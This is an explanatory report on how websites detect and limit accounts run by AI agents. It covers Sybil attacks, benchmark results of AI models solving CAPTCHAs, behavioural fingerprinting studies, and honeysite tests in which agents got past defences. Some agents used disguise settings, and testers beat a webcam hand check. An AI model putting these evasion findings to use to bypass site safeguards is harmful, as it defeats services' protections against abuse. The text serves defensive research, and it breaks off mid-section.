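# How online services can recognise, limit and attribute accounts run by AI agents

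## Online accounts and what AI agents change about them

An online account consists of a record that a service (such as a shop, a forum or a company that rents out servers) keeps about one customer, and a credential that the customer uses on later visits to show that the record is theirs. The credential may be a password, an access key or a signed certificate. Until recently, its holder was nearly always a person. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as filling in forms on websites, and people now give agents their passwords and let them open accounts. Computerworld (2026) reported that since the spring of 2026 an agent has been able to open an account with the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, start a paid subscription, register a domain name and receive an access key. A person must first accept the terms of service but need not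 be involved after that.

Online services use accounts for several purposes. An account carries a history, which distinguishes a seller with nine years of good reviews from a new one. It lets the service set limits, such as one free trial, one vote or four tickets per account, and it holds a means of payment. It also helps the service hold someone responsible for abuse, because an account that sends spam can lose its privileges and, in serious cases, its records can help a court identify the person behind it. These uses depend on the assumption that whoever uses the account is also the person making the request, as Loosemore (2026) explains in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for the heads of public services and businesses. Solicitors, carers and accountants have always been exceptions, but they mostly use specialist routes.

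### What a sign-up checks

Someone who wants to rent a server may face a fairly strict sign-up form that first asks for an email address. The company sends a link to that address, and clicking it shows that the applicant can read mail there. This gives the company a way to contact them and restore a lost password, but it shows very little about who they are, since anyone can hold several addresses.

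The next check is a code sent by text message, which ties the account to a phone number. A number usually costs something to get and keep, and one held for years is better evidence than a new one. NIST, the US standards institute, advises organisations that verify identities to check how long the phone subscription or email account has existed, and whether the number has recently moved to a new user or device.

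The company may then present a CAPTCHA, an automated test that should be easy for people and hard for software, to establish that a person is present at that moment. Next, a payment card shows that the applicant has access to money and lets the company rely on whatever checks the bank made when it issued the card. Only services with a lot to lose go on to require an identity document. The applicant photographs a passport and then their own face, and a trained member of staff or a program compares the two. This final step requires the most from the applicant and is the only one that aims to connect the account to a legal name.

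The email, phone and card steps all test possession, so an agent passes them without deception if its user has given it access to the mailbox, phone messages and card. None of these steps shows that today's applicant is a different person from yesterday's, and this causes much of the trouble with accounts that are easy to create.

### The Sybil attack

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many by opening many accounts. The name comes from a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the standard analysis, showed that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. The paper was about peer-to-peer systems, in which ordinary computers store one another's files or share out calculations with nobody in charge. Such a system might keep copies of a file on five machines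 in case one is faulty or hostile, but this gives no protection if the five are one machine using five names.

Without an authority, a member of the network can test newcomers directly or rely on members it has already accepted to vouch for them. A direct test sets a task that one machine could not do in place of two, such as storing a large block of data or solving a computational puzzle within a time limit. Douceur proved two limits on direct tests. First, the weakest honest participant has to be able to pass, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass ρ times (rounded down). Someone with 500 times the computing power can pose as 500 members. Second, that ceiling holds only if everyone takes the test at the same moment. If newcomers take it one after another, the attacker can finish one test, free the machine and start the next, so there is no limit on the number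 of false identities.

Vouching does not solve the problem either. If a network admits anyone for whom q existing members vouch, a group that controls q identities can admit as many invented members as it likes. Douceur concluded that the conditions for preventing such attacks on a large system are "neither justifiable as assumptions nor practically realizable".

The impossibility result for peer-to-peer networks doesn't apply directly to a website, because a website has an operator who could in principle demand a passport from every visitor. But the result still describes what happens when the operator demands less. People sign up one at a time, over months and years, so the condition that everyone take the test at once is never met. A test of effort at sign-up therefore adds work for each account without limiting the number of accounts.

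Douceur's remarks on relying on an outside authority also apply to online accounts. One storage system of the time told its members apart partly by their internet addresses, so it implicitly relied on the body that hands those addresses out. A proposed privacy feature for the next generation of addresses would have removed much of the protection this gave, though the feature had nothing to do with file storage. A service that counts phone numbers or email accounts as people relies in the same way on companies it doesn't control.

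The damage from easily created accounts depends on what the service limits per account. A service accepts the loss on a free trial once per customer, but a customer who opens a new account each month never pays. In a vote, whoever opens the most accounts wins. Reviews can be skewed in the same way. By Douceur's arithmetic, if a system can tolerate a fraction φ of false identities and each attacker holds g of them, attackers can make up only about φ/g of its participants. A review site that stays useful with up to 20% fakes therefore reaches its limit once about 2% of its reviewers hold ten accounts each. Bans are weakened most directly, because a banned user loses only the old account's history and whatever it takes to open a new one.

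Tedium used to hold all this back. Douceur opened the paper with a line from Judith Donath, who studied early online communities, reporting a claim that only "time and energy" limit how many personas a person can keep online. Agents have plenty of both, and Cloudflare wrote in a position paper of November 2026 that they "don't tire, they run around the clock, they act in parallel" (reported at length in Rijo (2026), *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). Cloudflare argued that much of the web, from how sites plan capacity to how they earn money, rests on the assumption that users have human limits.

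There is less evidence on whether agents are already opening accounts in bulk. Loosemore surveyed mainly British public services in August 2026 and found that AI was adding to the volume or complexity of what people submit, but did not find large numbers of submissions from agents acting on their own. In one Dutch municipality, objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform for filing them. These objections came from real residents with real houses, so a check for duplicate or invented people would not have stopped any of them.

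### Recognising, limiting, attributing

The Dutch case shows that dealing with agents involves at least three different tasks: telling agents from people; limiting how much any one party can do, whether by hand or by software; and attribution, which means linking an account's actions to someone who can answer for them.

A ticket site that sells at most four seats per customer shows why recognising agents, limiting accounts and attributing them to people are separate problems. If the site could detect and block every agent, a tout who opened thirty accounts by hand could still buy 120 seats. If it could instead hold everyone to one account without learning their names, the tout would get only four seats, but if he bought them with a stolen card, the site couldn't tell the bank who he was. If it had a verified legal name for each account, it could identify him to the bank, and it could also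 enforce the four-seat limit by comparing names across accounts. It still couldn't tell whether a customer who disputes an order placed it herself or whether her agent misread an instruction.

People in the industry have started to say that recognition gets too much attention. Cloudflare's *Everything we launched during Agents Week* says "Bots aren't always bad, and humans aren't always good", and the example of the ticket tout supports this. But recognition still has some value. A forum may want human conversation for its own sake, and a shop handling a disputed order needs to know whether software placed it.

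Attribution also becomes harder once an agent stands between the customer and the service, because a request no longer comes from a single party. Loosemore lists what a service would need to know: who runs the agent, which agent is asking, who told it to act, what that person allowed, whether this request stays within the permission, and how to stop the agent and put things right. Existing bot defences can detect suspicious or unusually busy traffic, but they generally can't determine whether a real customer asked the software to cancel a contract. Agents can also pass work to other agents, and Tech Policy Press calls dividing responsibility along such chains a harder question than the technical standards.

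### Where the agent runs

How much of this a service can find out depends largely on whose machine the agent uses. Here, the operator is the company or person that runs the agent's software and servers, and the user is the person the agent acts for.

Many consumer agents run on the operator's servers. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, personal agents launched in September 2026, each control a browser in a data centre. The service sees the operator's network addresses and browser. If the operator cooperates, each request also carries a cryptographic signature that shows which company sent it. But the service cannot see which user the agent is acting for. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), the position paper mentioned above, describes such agents as intermediaries that "strip user visibility". Thousands of customers can look like one very busy visitor, so a service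 that blocks that visitor because of one abuser blocks them all. Sites used to deal with older intermediaries, such as VPNs that hide a visitor's address, by asking people to switch them off. Rijo reports that Cloudflare thinks sites will lose this option once most traffic comes through agents, though it gives no date. A hosted agent does at least have a company behind it, and Cloudflare has proposed that every company running AI bots should publish the legal entity responsible and a point of contact.

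When an agent runs in the user's own browser, the service can recognise the user but may not detect the agent. Loosemore notes that the service may receive the same cookies, account identity and device signals as it would from the person, because the agent is using the same browser on the same laptop. Loosemore advises treating a valid session as evidence that somebody controls the account, not as proof that a human performed the action.

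The remaining case is an agent that someone runs on a private machine using an open-weight model, an AI model whose files anyone can download. The user and the operator may be the same person, who decides what the agent discloses. No company signs the agent's requests, and no model provider has a customer record or can switch the agent off. The service sees a browser and a network address, and has to decide whether to trust them. If an agent program on a home computer instead sends its questions to a commercial model, the model's provider does have a customer record.

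### How many agents there are

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up a Muse agent between its release on 8 September 2026 and Meta's earnings call on 21 October, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. A quarter of them use it daily. Shopping is the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* describes internal data with smaller figures for use some weeks after the launch, when a little over 3 million people prompted Muse in a given week and over 4 million used it in some way.

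OpenAI first offered Dots only to subscribers on its expensive Pro plan. On 2 December 2026 it extended them to its $20-a-month plan (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*), in a release that OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes as worldwide. More important here, Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*), which makes handing an agent one's logins an ordinary function of a consumer product.

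Figures for web traffic are larger but less informative about accounts. Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) reports a Cloudflare count in which automated systems made 57.5% of requests for web content in June 2026. That count covers every kind of bot, including search-engine crawlers that never open an account. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) calls AI agents the fastest-growing part of automated traffic, and at a press briefing in August the company put the growth at about 1,700% in a year, according to DeveloperZine's *AIエージェント向けのWebと実行環境は、人間向けと何が違うのか*. That growth may have started from a small base, and Cloudflare sells tools for managing this traffic. There is little doubt that agent traffic is growing, but none of these figures is a count of the accounts that agents hold or have opened, which would be more useful.

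### The proposals

Companies and researchers have put forward seven main ways of dealing with such accounts.

- CAPTCHAs put a puzzle in front of the visitor that people should find easy and software hard.
- Behavioural detection compares a visitor's browser and conduct with a fingerprint, a set of traits by which a service recognises a kind of visitor.
- Agent identifiers, which Lee, in *The age of agents*, sets out for Cloudflare's network and which a proposed internet standard called Web Bot Auth would make general, let operators sign their agents' requests cryptographically.
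- Accounts tied to a known person rest on delegation, a recorded, limited and revocable permission from a user to an agent.
- Personhood credentials are digital proofs that the holder is a real and distinct person, without saying which one.
- Anonymous rate limits cap what one party can do without revealing who that party is, using tokens such as those of Privacy Pass, a scheme described in PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'*.
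- Know-your-customer checks would have the companies that rent out computing power or sell access to AI models verify the legal identity of their customers.

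## CAPTCHAs: tests meant to be easy for people and hard for software

A typical CAPTCHA asks the visitor to type some distorted letters or pick the photographs that contain a bridge. The name is short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". A program sets and marks the task, so a site can put a CAPTCHA in front of every sign-up form without hiring anybody.

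The main argument for keeping CAPTCHAs is that they require little from anyone. A visitor gives no name, phone number or document, and no outside body has to vouch for them. Operators don't have to cooperate either, so an agent on a private machine meets the same puzzle as an agent from a large company. The site only needs a task on which people and machines differ. The tests can keep working as models learn to solve old puzzles, as long as designers can produce new ones about as fast. They can also work when software sometimes passes. If a program passes one time in twenty, its owner pays for about twenty attempts per account, while a person loses half a minute. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue for new designs on roughly these grounds in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*. Their software generates most of its puzzles together with the answers, so replacing a set that has stopped working should take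 little effort.

Even a perfect CAPTCHA would only recognise software, so it wouldn't stop a ticket tout who opens thirty accounts by hand. A pass shows that a person was there at that moment, but not that the same person takes the actions that follow. A CAPTCHA also can't distinguish a spammer's agent from one that a customer has sent to book a table, which matters more now that millions of people have such agents. Researchers disagree about whether agents should pass. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, treat a failed CAPTCHA as a shortcoming of the agent, because it can't yet stand in for its user, while Liu and colleagues treat it as evidence that the defence works.

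### Early puzzles, and how people and bots did on them

Luis von Ahn and three colleagues introduced the idea in a 2003 paper, *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security*. A test built on an unsolved AI problem works only until somebody solves it. The earliest puzzles showed distorted text, which automated tools could read with over 99% accuracy by 2014, according to *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023). Websites moved on to picture grids, sliding puzzle pieces and small games. Instead of software, some attackers use CAPTCHA farms, which are businesses that pay people to solve the puzzles.

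Searles and colleagues studied the burden CAPTCHAs place on ordinary visitors. They inspected 200 of the most popular websites and found that Google's reCAPTCHA was by far the most common type, appearing on 68 of them. They then recruited 1,400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to solve a total of 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds in use. They compared these results with the fastest published results for bots.

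| Type of CAPTCHA | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Bots: seconds | Bots: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick-box (reCAPTCHA) | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| Picture grid (reCAPTCHA) | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| Picture grid (hCaptcha) | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Sliding piece (Geetest) | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |

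On these figures, the bots were more accurate than people wherever there is a score for both, and they were usually faster. The comparison is rough because other research groups had built the bots, each for one kind of puzzle, and nobody tested people and bots side by side. The accuracy for distorted text measures how often people who saw the same puzzle agreed, and it rises from 65% to 85% overall if capitalisation is ignored. On reCAPTCHA's picture grids, the bot was barely ahead.

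People solved CAPTCHAs more slowly, and gave up more often, when the puzzles interrupted another task. In the main study, half the participants solved the puzzles as a standalone task and half met them while filling in sign-up forms. The sign-up group took about 27% longer on average. In a follow-up, 174 of the 574 people who started gave up before the end, and those with forms to fill in were more than twice as likely to give up. The participants were paid workers, not shoppers, so the rate may differ for shops, but CAPTCHAs probably drive away some customers.

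In 2023, an attacker still had to build or buy a separate bot for each kind of CAPTCHA. General-purpose AI models have largely removed that need, because one model can read the instructions, look at the picture and answer.

### Naming an object and pointing to it

How well AI models solve CAPTCHAs depends heavily on the puzzle. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were strong at the time, on 378 puzzles of 18 types, drawn from real services and synthetic sources. Given the same instructions as a human visitor, the seven models solved 42.3% on average, and the best solved 50–60%.

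Those averages cover wide differences between puzzle types. Wang and colleagues classed 11 of the 18 types as broken, meaning that the seven models together averaged over 40% in both rounds of tests. These included picking out an animal, matching objects and following a path. Another type was borderline, and the models stayed below 20% on the remaining six. Those six involved placing a dot at the end of a road, clicking icons in a given order, finding the largest of several areas, adding up dice, selecting the right patches of a picture and matching a rotation. The rotation puzzle already looked close to being broken.

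The threshold for calling a test broken is only 40% because services usually allow more than one attempt. If a program passes a single attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, it passes at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With three attempts, a program with a 40% success rate per attempt gets through 78% of the time, and one with a 60% rate gets through 94% of the time. A program with a 10% rate still gets through 27% of the time, which is a lot for a test that protects free accounts.

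The models' written reasoning helps to explain the split. On the hard types, they often wrote out the right procedure and then gave the wrong answer. In one puzzle, GPT-5 correctly wrote how to trace a road from a car to the road's far end, then placed its dot more than 700 pixels away. In another, it wrote that it was counting only the top faces of the dice, but reached 92 when the total was 69. The models were much better at tasks that need only a rough impression of the picture, such as recognising a bridge, than at tasks that need an exact position, such as clicking on the end of a road. To test this, Wang and colleagues redesigned the animal puzzle to require precise locations and some counting, and the success rate of leading models fell from over 95% to zero.

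They also estimated that solving one of the broken types cost less than 10 US cents per success. Earlier research put the price of a human solver at between half a cent and 2 cents, so paid people may still have been the cheaper option in 2025 for someone opening accounts in bulk. Better puzzles would not keep paid solvers out, because CAPTCHAs are meant to let people in.

By the following spring the models had improved, including at pointing. In a study published in June 2026, Song and colleagues had eight models operate a browser and work through ten families of puzzle, from text transcription to sliders, jigsaws and scrambled tiles. On a clean page, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70.0%. The weaker models were far behind, with Qwen-Max averaging 9.4%. Five of the eight models transcribed text almost perfectly. Opus 4.6 was still weakest at clicking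 icons in the right order (55.5%), but it scored 96.5% when the items were objects in photographs. GPT-5 had managed 10% at clicking items in order in Wang and colleagues' tests, but the two studies used different puzzles and set-ups, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Clutter, harder versions and checks on process

Puzzles are easier for an agent when each appears alone on a clean page. Song and colleagues therefore ran the same puzzle families on pages full of irrelevant content and decoys, where the agent first had to find the real puzzle. Opus 4.6 dropped to 79.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 65.8%, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 70.4%. These scores are noisy. GPT-5.4 did better on sliders with clutter (100%) than without it (68.5%), so a difference of a few points is weak evidence. Clutter seems to be only a minor obstacle for the best models.

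Making the puzzles themselves harder had a bigger effect. When Song and colleagues tightened the tolerances and made the wrong options more confusing in five of the puzzle families, Opus 4.6 averaged 62%, GPT-5.4 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24%.

Scores fell most when the test also checked how an agent had reached its answer. The page recorded clicks, drags and intermediate states, and a correct answer counted only if those actions fitted the task. A slider, for instance, had to show a believable drag. Across the eight families that allow such a check, Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8% and GPT-5.4 from 65.8% to 26.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell least, from 71.3% to 45.0%.

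Much of this drop came from puzzles that depend on continuous or careful movement. Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the sliders when only its answers counted, but passed only 10% with the check. On scrambled tiles it fell from 96.5% to zero. It lost almost nothing on a board puzzle, where the player moves pieces in discrete legal steps. The models had apparently learned to find answers without learning to move through a page as a person does.

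The main results don't show how many real visitors would also fail process checks, because they include no score for people. A strict rule about what counts as a natural drag could turn away someone with an unsteady hand. The advantage of these checks may not last either, since Wang and colleagues cite research in which automated solvers got past both puzzles and checks on behaviour. A site that judges movement also already has most of what it needs to score visitors without a puzzle.

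### Puzzles designed around what agents do badly

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues designed new puzzles around weaknesses that earlier research had found in models, rather than adding checks to familiar puzzles. Their 27 types of puzzle involve tasks such as judging shadows and reflections, counting holes, tracking an object that briefly disappears, and dragging pieces into place. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, taking 31 seconds on average. The best of six models, GPT-5.2 on its highest reasoning setting, solved 5.9%.

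Some of that gap comes from how Liu and colleagues chose the puzzles. They tried each candidate family on one strong model, Gemini 3 Flash, and kept it only if the model passed less than 30% of the time and people passed more than 90%. Five other models also failed on the puzzles picked this way, which suggests that the models share weaknesses. The top score, GPT-5.2's 5.9%, probably means only 8 passes out of 135, because its results by family are all multiples of 20%, as they would be if it had tried five puzzles of each.

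When Liu and colleagues let Gemini 3 Flash reason more before acting, its score rose only from 0.6% to 3.2%. GPT-5.2's run cost about $3,122, or roughly $390 per puzzle solved if the guess of 135 puzzles is right, which strongly supports the economic argument for CAPTCHAs. Some failures had little to do with seeing or reasoning. On one jigsaw, the agent looked at the right part of the page but pressed the submit button without dragging a piece.

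*Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its CAPTCHA on people's ability to see a shape in a field of dots when the shape's dots move differently from the rest, even if any single frame looks like noise. Each of its 600 three-second videos hides a four-character text, a rotating object such as a planter, or a person, shown as a few points of light, performing an action. The visitor watches the looping video and picks one of six answers.

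Thirty people got 99.6% right. Ten models working through the same browser-control software got between 13.8% and 16.8%, where random guessing gives 16.7%. GPT-5.4 got 20.8% with its own built-in computer control, still close to guessing.

This is the best explained of the results because Zhang and colleagues ran a control experiment that removed only the moving background and kept the same questions, answers and web page. GPT-5.4 rose from 16.8% to 61.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 13.8% to 68.0%. On the hidden texts, most models then scored 96% or more. So the agents could read the letters and operate the page, but they couldn't separate the letters from the moving dots around them. Giving the models the videos directly, without a browser, barely helped, and the best score was 20.9%. The human actions are a partial exception. Even without the background, no browser agent scored above 30% on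 them, so the models also seem to have trouble understanding the movement itself.

The design is weak as a gate for accounts because random guessing succeeds too often. With six options, a program that guesses passes one attempt in six, and if a site allows three attempts, it gets in 42% of the time. Liu and colleagues argue that a CAPTCHA is secure only if machines almost never pass it, and a single six-way question can't meet that standard however hard the video is.

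The human scores in both studies also deserve some caution. People got 98.8% and 99.6% on these new puzzles, whereas Searles and colleagues measured 71–85% on most of the deployed CAPTCHAs for which they had figures. The new puzzles may be easier for people, but the participants were also a small group who had agreed to solve puzzles. A tired customer using a damaged phone would probably do worse.

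### One set of models, very different scores

The scores in these studies range from near-perfect to no better than chance, and the use of different models does not explain most of that range. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all appear in both of the later studies, and their scores vary nearly as much.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten puzzle families, clean page (Song and colleagues) | 90.0% | 70.0% | 73.8% |
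| The same families, cluttered page | 79.2% | 70.4% | 65.8% |
| Harder versions of five families | 62.0% | 37.0% | 24.0% |
| Eight families, process checked too | 23.8% | 26.3% | 45.0% |
| Moving dots, background removed (Zhang and colleagues) | 54.7% | 61.7% | 68.0% |
| Moving dots, full version | 15.3% | 16.8% | 13.8% |

Most of the variation therefore comes from the test, especially the kind of task. The best models usually find the answer when everything they need is in one still picture, but they guess when it exists only in the movement between frames. Having to interact with the test also causes errors, mainly for weaker models. With the background removed, the model GLM-4.6V scored 39.7% through a browser and 64.0% when it only had to answer a question about the video. Checks on process also catch agents that reach the right answer in an unusual way. A general claim that AI can or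 can't solve CAPTCHAs means little unless the kind of CAPTCHA is specified.

### How long a new test lasts

About eleven years passed between von Ahn's paper and tools that read distorted text with over 99% accuracy, although software could read particular versions much sooner. Software has become able to solve puzzles that need some logic more quickly. Open CaptchaWorld, the public collection from which Wang and colleagues took their main set, dates from May 2025. By February 2026, Liu and colleagues had found that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved its animal puzzle every time and its "Bingo" puzzle, in which the visitor swaps two cells to complete a line, 80–90% of the time.

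The 2026 designs are too new to judge fairly. Liu and colleagues' puzzles are ten months old, and the models they tested date from late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 60% of one jigsaw family in that study, while every other model scored zero. Its successor, Opus 4.6, solved 98% of the jigsaws in Song and colleagues' study, though those were a different design. Puzzles based on hidden motion have held up better so far. Five of six models scored zero on the one such family in Liu and colleagues' study, and newer models did no better than guessing on Zhang and colleagues' version. However, Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026 using models from the spring, and they say explicitly that they are measuring a gap in current agents, not a permanent inability.

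A laboratory result is also a fairly weak test of a defence, because hardly anyone has had a reason to work at beating puzzles that don't yet protect anything valuable. The record of deployed CAPTCHAs suggests that people start trying once there is something to gain.

None of these studies covers the strongest models now available, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The nearest evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google researchers published on 24 November. It consists of 544 questions that people find easy, though it isn't a CAPTCHA benchmark. Some questions are in text and others use pictures, such as one about how many coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The researchers started with questions that at least one of five leading models had got wrong, then wrote close variants of each.

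On Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, the five best of 18 models answered 96–98% correctly on a single attempt. When they had to be right on every repeated attempt and every variant, the average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which uses 2,876 visual questions that people can easily answer, also found consistent weaknesses in models.

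The weakness in seeing is real, but it is of limited use to a website. Kelly and colleagues care about consistency because a business wants software that never fails, but someone opening accounts only needs to pass often enough, so the single-attempt score matters more here. The 96–98% score combines text and pictures, so the score on pictures alone is presumably lower. Even so, the questions were chosen because models had stumbled on them, and the best models now get nearly all of them right. CAPTCHAs that ask an easy question about a still picture therefore seem unlikely to distinguish people from the newest agents. The exam doesn't involve clicking, dragging or hidden motion, so it doesn't show whether those agents would also pass a process check or a hidden-motion test.

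### Google's phone and hand checks

Google has started to look for evidence other than solved puzzles. Its decisions matter most here because about 97% of the 15.2 million websites with CAPTCHAs in one large dataset, cited by Searles and colleagues, used its reCAPTCHA service.

In the spring of 2026, Google began to require that Android phones have a recent version of Google Play Services, the background software that Google's apps and many others rely on, for reCAPTCHA (McNeal, 2026, *Google wants you to prove you're human with a controversial new reCAPTCHA*). Most owners will never notice the requirement, but it shuts out people who have deliberately removed Google's software. Like the phone number and payment card requested at sign-up, it concerns what the visitor owns, whereas a puzzle measures something the visitor can do. An agent working on its user's own phone would also have the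 required software.

The other change is a trial in which the visitor waves at a webcam. According to Google's *Hand gesture verification*, reCAPTCHA asks for camera access, records one or more short videos of the visitor's hand making gestures, and extracts the positions of 21 points on the knuckles. A model then decides whether the hand is real. Biometric Update's *Google brings liveness detection to anti-bot verification* classes this as a "liveness" check, which looks for signs of a living body rather than a correct answer. This is in a way a sensible response to the benchmarks, since an agent has no hand, even if it gets better at puzzles.

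However, the check has only the camera's video from which to work out whether there was a hand. *Google testing controversial webcam-based reCAPTCHA that asks for a hand scan* (James, 2026) reports that testers had got past it by the beginning of July 2026. This was a trial, and Google may well improve the check. A more basic limit is the fallback. McNeal notes that visitors who fail the gesture, or can't make it, get the older visual and audio puzzles instead. Google has little choice about this, because many people have no webcam or can't move their hands in the required way. But the gesture check therefore can't keep out any agent that can solve those puzzles.

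The video check also loses some of the appeal of earlier CAPTCHAs, because visitors who once had to type a few distorted letters must now decide whether to trust Google with a view of the room. Google states that it never links the videos to anyone's identity, records no sound, and deletes the videos after the check. Privacy Guides' *Google Wants to Scan Your Hand for its reCAPTCHA* (2026) objects that a camera can also pick up a face or documents on a desk, and that Google's documentation doesn't mention processing the video on the visitor's own device.

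## Detecting agents by their browsers and behaviour

A website can also assess visitors without setting them a task. It can use where the connection comes from, what the browser reports about itself, and how the visitor types and scrolls. A detector compares these traces with the fingerprints of known visitors and scores the visit. The site can then let the visitor continue, ask for a further check or block the visit.

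Detecting agents by their browsers and behaviour is useful mainly because it works on agents that don't identify themselves. Operators can have their agents sign their requests, but someone opening accounts to send spam has good reason not to. Detection also disturbs ordinary customers less than CAPTCHAs, which make some people give up, because most people never notice a script scoring them in the background.

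Cloudflare's Precursor is a script that follows a visitor through a whole session. Cloudflare began rolling it out to all customers on 13 July 2026, according to the company's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026). Elmore and Wolters's *Introducing Precursor* argues that software can pass for a person in short bursts, such as the few seconds a CAPTCHA takes, but that doing so for an entire visit costs more and fails more often. Cloudflare's technology chief, Dane Knecht, contrasted session-long monitoring with "checking an ID at the gate" in comments to SiliconANGLE (2026). Real customers should also see fewer puzzles, because the site has more evidence before it interrupts anyone.

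Roundtable sells a detector called Proof of Human. According to a summary in its *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*, people and language models work under fundamentally different constraints, and scaling AI up will only widen the gap. If so, detection has better prospects than puzzles, because more capable agents would be no harder to recognise.

### Network, browser and behaviour

Before a page loads, the site can see the visitor's IP address and how the visitor's software sets up an encrypted connection, which differs between kinds of program. The address does little to distinguish an agent running on its user's laptop from the user, because they share it. Once the page loads, a script can read what the browser reports about itself and the computer. Many people share any one of these values, but few share the whole combination, called a fingerprint, so companies can also use it to track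 people. The site can collect evidence from behaviour, such as typing and scrolling, only after the visitor starts using the page.

The order matters on a sign-up form, where a site may have to decide quickly. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded visits by six AI agents, three conventional crawlers and people to a website they built. A simple classifier that combined the layers labelled the complete visits with 100% accuracy. After only three requests, its F1 score was above 0.6, which is much better than guessing but too low to justify turning customers away.

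F1 combines two rates. Precision, *P*, is the share of visits assigned to a type that belong to it, and recall, *R*, is the share of visits of that type that the classifier finds. F1 equals 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so a classifier can't get a high score by flagging every visit.

### FP-Agent: seven agents and 56 students

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) reports the most detailed test of behaviour. The researchers built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. Seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, each made 1,000 visits. Fifty-six undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, in 546 recorded sessions. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the data and used it to label the rest as one of the seven agents or a person.

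The classifier's F1 was about 0.82 using browser traits alone and above 0.99 using behaviour alone. It made no mistakes on the test data when it used both.

Most of the errors behind the 0.82 were confusions among three agents, whose browsers can look identical when they run on the same computer, rather than between agents and people. No agent shared a browser fingerprint with a student, but Wang and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because the students used their own computers and the agents ran on different ones. An agent working in a customer's own browser would presumably look much more like that customer. Behaviour is most useful in this case, because the agent may still use the page differently from the customer.

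Behaviour takes time to observe, however. With behaviour alone, the classifier's score levelled off after roughly three minutes, by which time most agents had finished the task. Adding browser traits shortened the time to about a minute. That is fast enough to stop a purchase at the end of a long visit, but may be too slow for a short sign-up form.

The researchers then switched on two free Cloudflare controls for AI bots and sent the same agents back. Six of the seven completed the tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so the block probably depended on Manus identifying itself. The free controls mainly target crawlers that collect text, and the test came before Precursor, so the results don't show how well Cloudflare's best product works. Elmore and Wolters give no detection or false-alarm rates for Precursor, so it is hard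 to tell how much it improves on the free controls.

### Nine protected sites

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, a French team (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested website defences using nine "honeysites", which are websites that exist only to record visitors. Each had a different defence or combination of defences, including CAPTCHAs, computational puzzles, Cloudflare's free tools and written requests for bots to stay out. The team sent in six AI agents and several older kinds of bot, and also visited the sites by hand.

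Two agents got into all nine sites: OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's machine, and Claude for Chrome when it used Claude Sonnet 4.5. ChatGPT Agent got into seven, failing on the two that used Turnstile, Cloudflare's replacement for the CAPTCHA. Combining defences stopped most of the tools, though Fayolle and colleagues point out that multiple CAPTCHAs would also tire real visitors.

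The same visits still contained enough information to identify the visitors. A classifier using only network addresses was right 60% of the time, and one using only browser traits was right 93%. One using all the technical layers was right 99.3% of the time, averaged over ten runs. None of these classifiers used typing or scrolling, so in principle a site could recognise these agents soon after the page loads.

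Disguise often backfired. Some of the agents have settings that are supposed to make them look less like software, and the team tried them. The hosted version of one agent, Browser Use, got into six or seven of the nine sites without its disguise, depending on the model, but only four with it. An agent that changes some of its traits can end up with a combination that hardly ever occurs on a real computer, and the inconsistency stands out more than the original traits did. The pattern wasn't uniform, though. The agent Crawl4AI got into five sites normally, four with one of its disguises and six with the other. Some of Browser Use's trouble also came from the way the company hosted its disguised version, which it could presumably change. The results therefore show that the disguises of early 2026 were clumsy, and I would be wary of—

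or at least slow to draw—the conclusion that better ones would fail too.

### Why agents pass defences that could catch them

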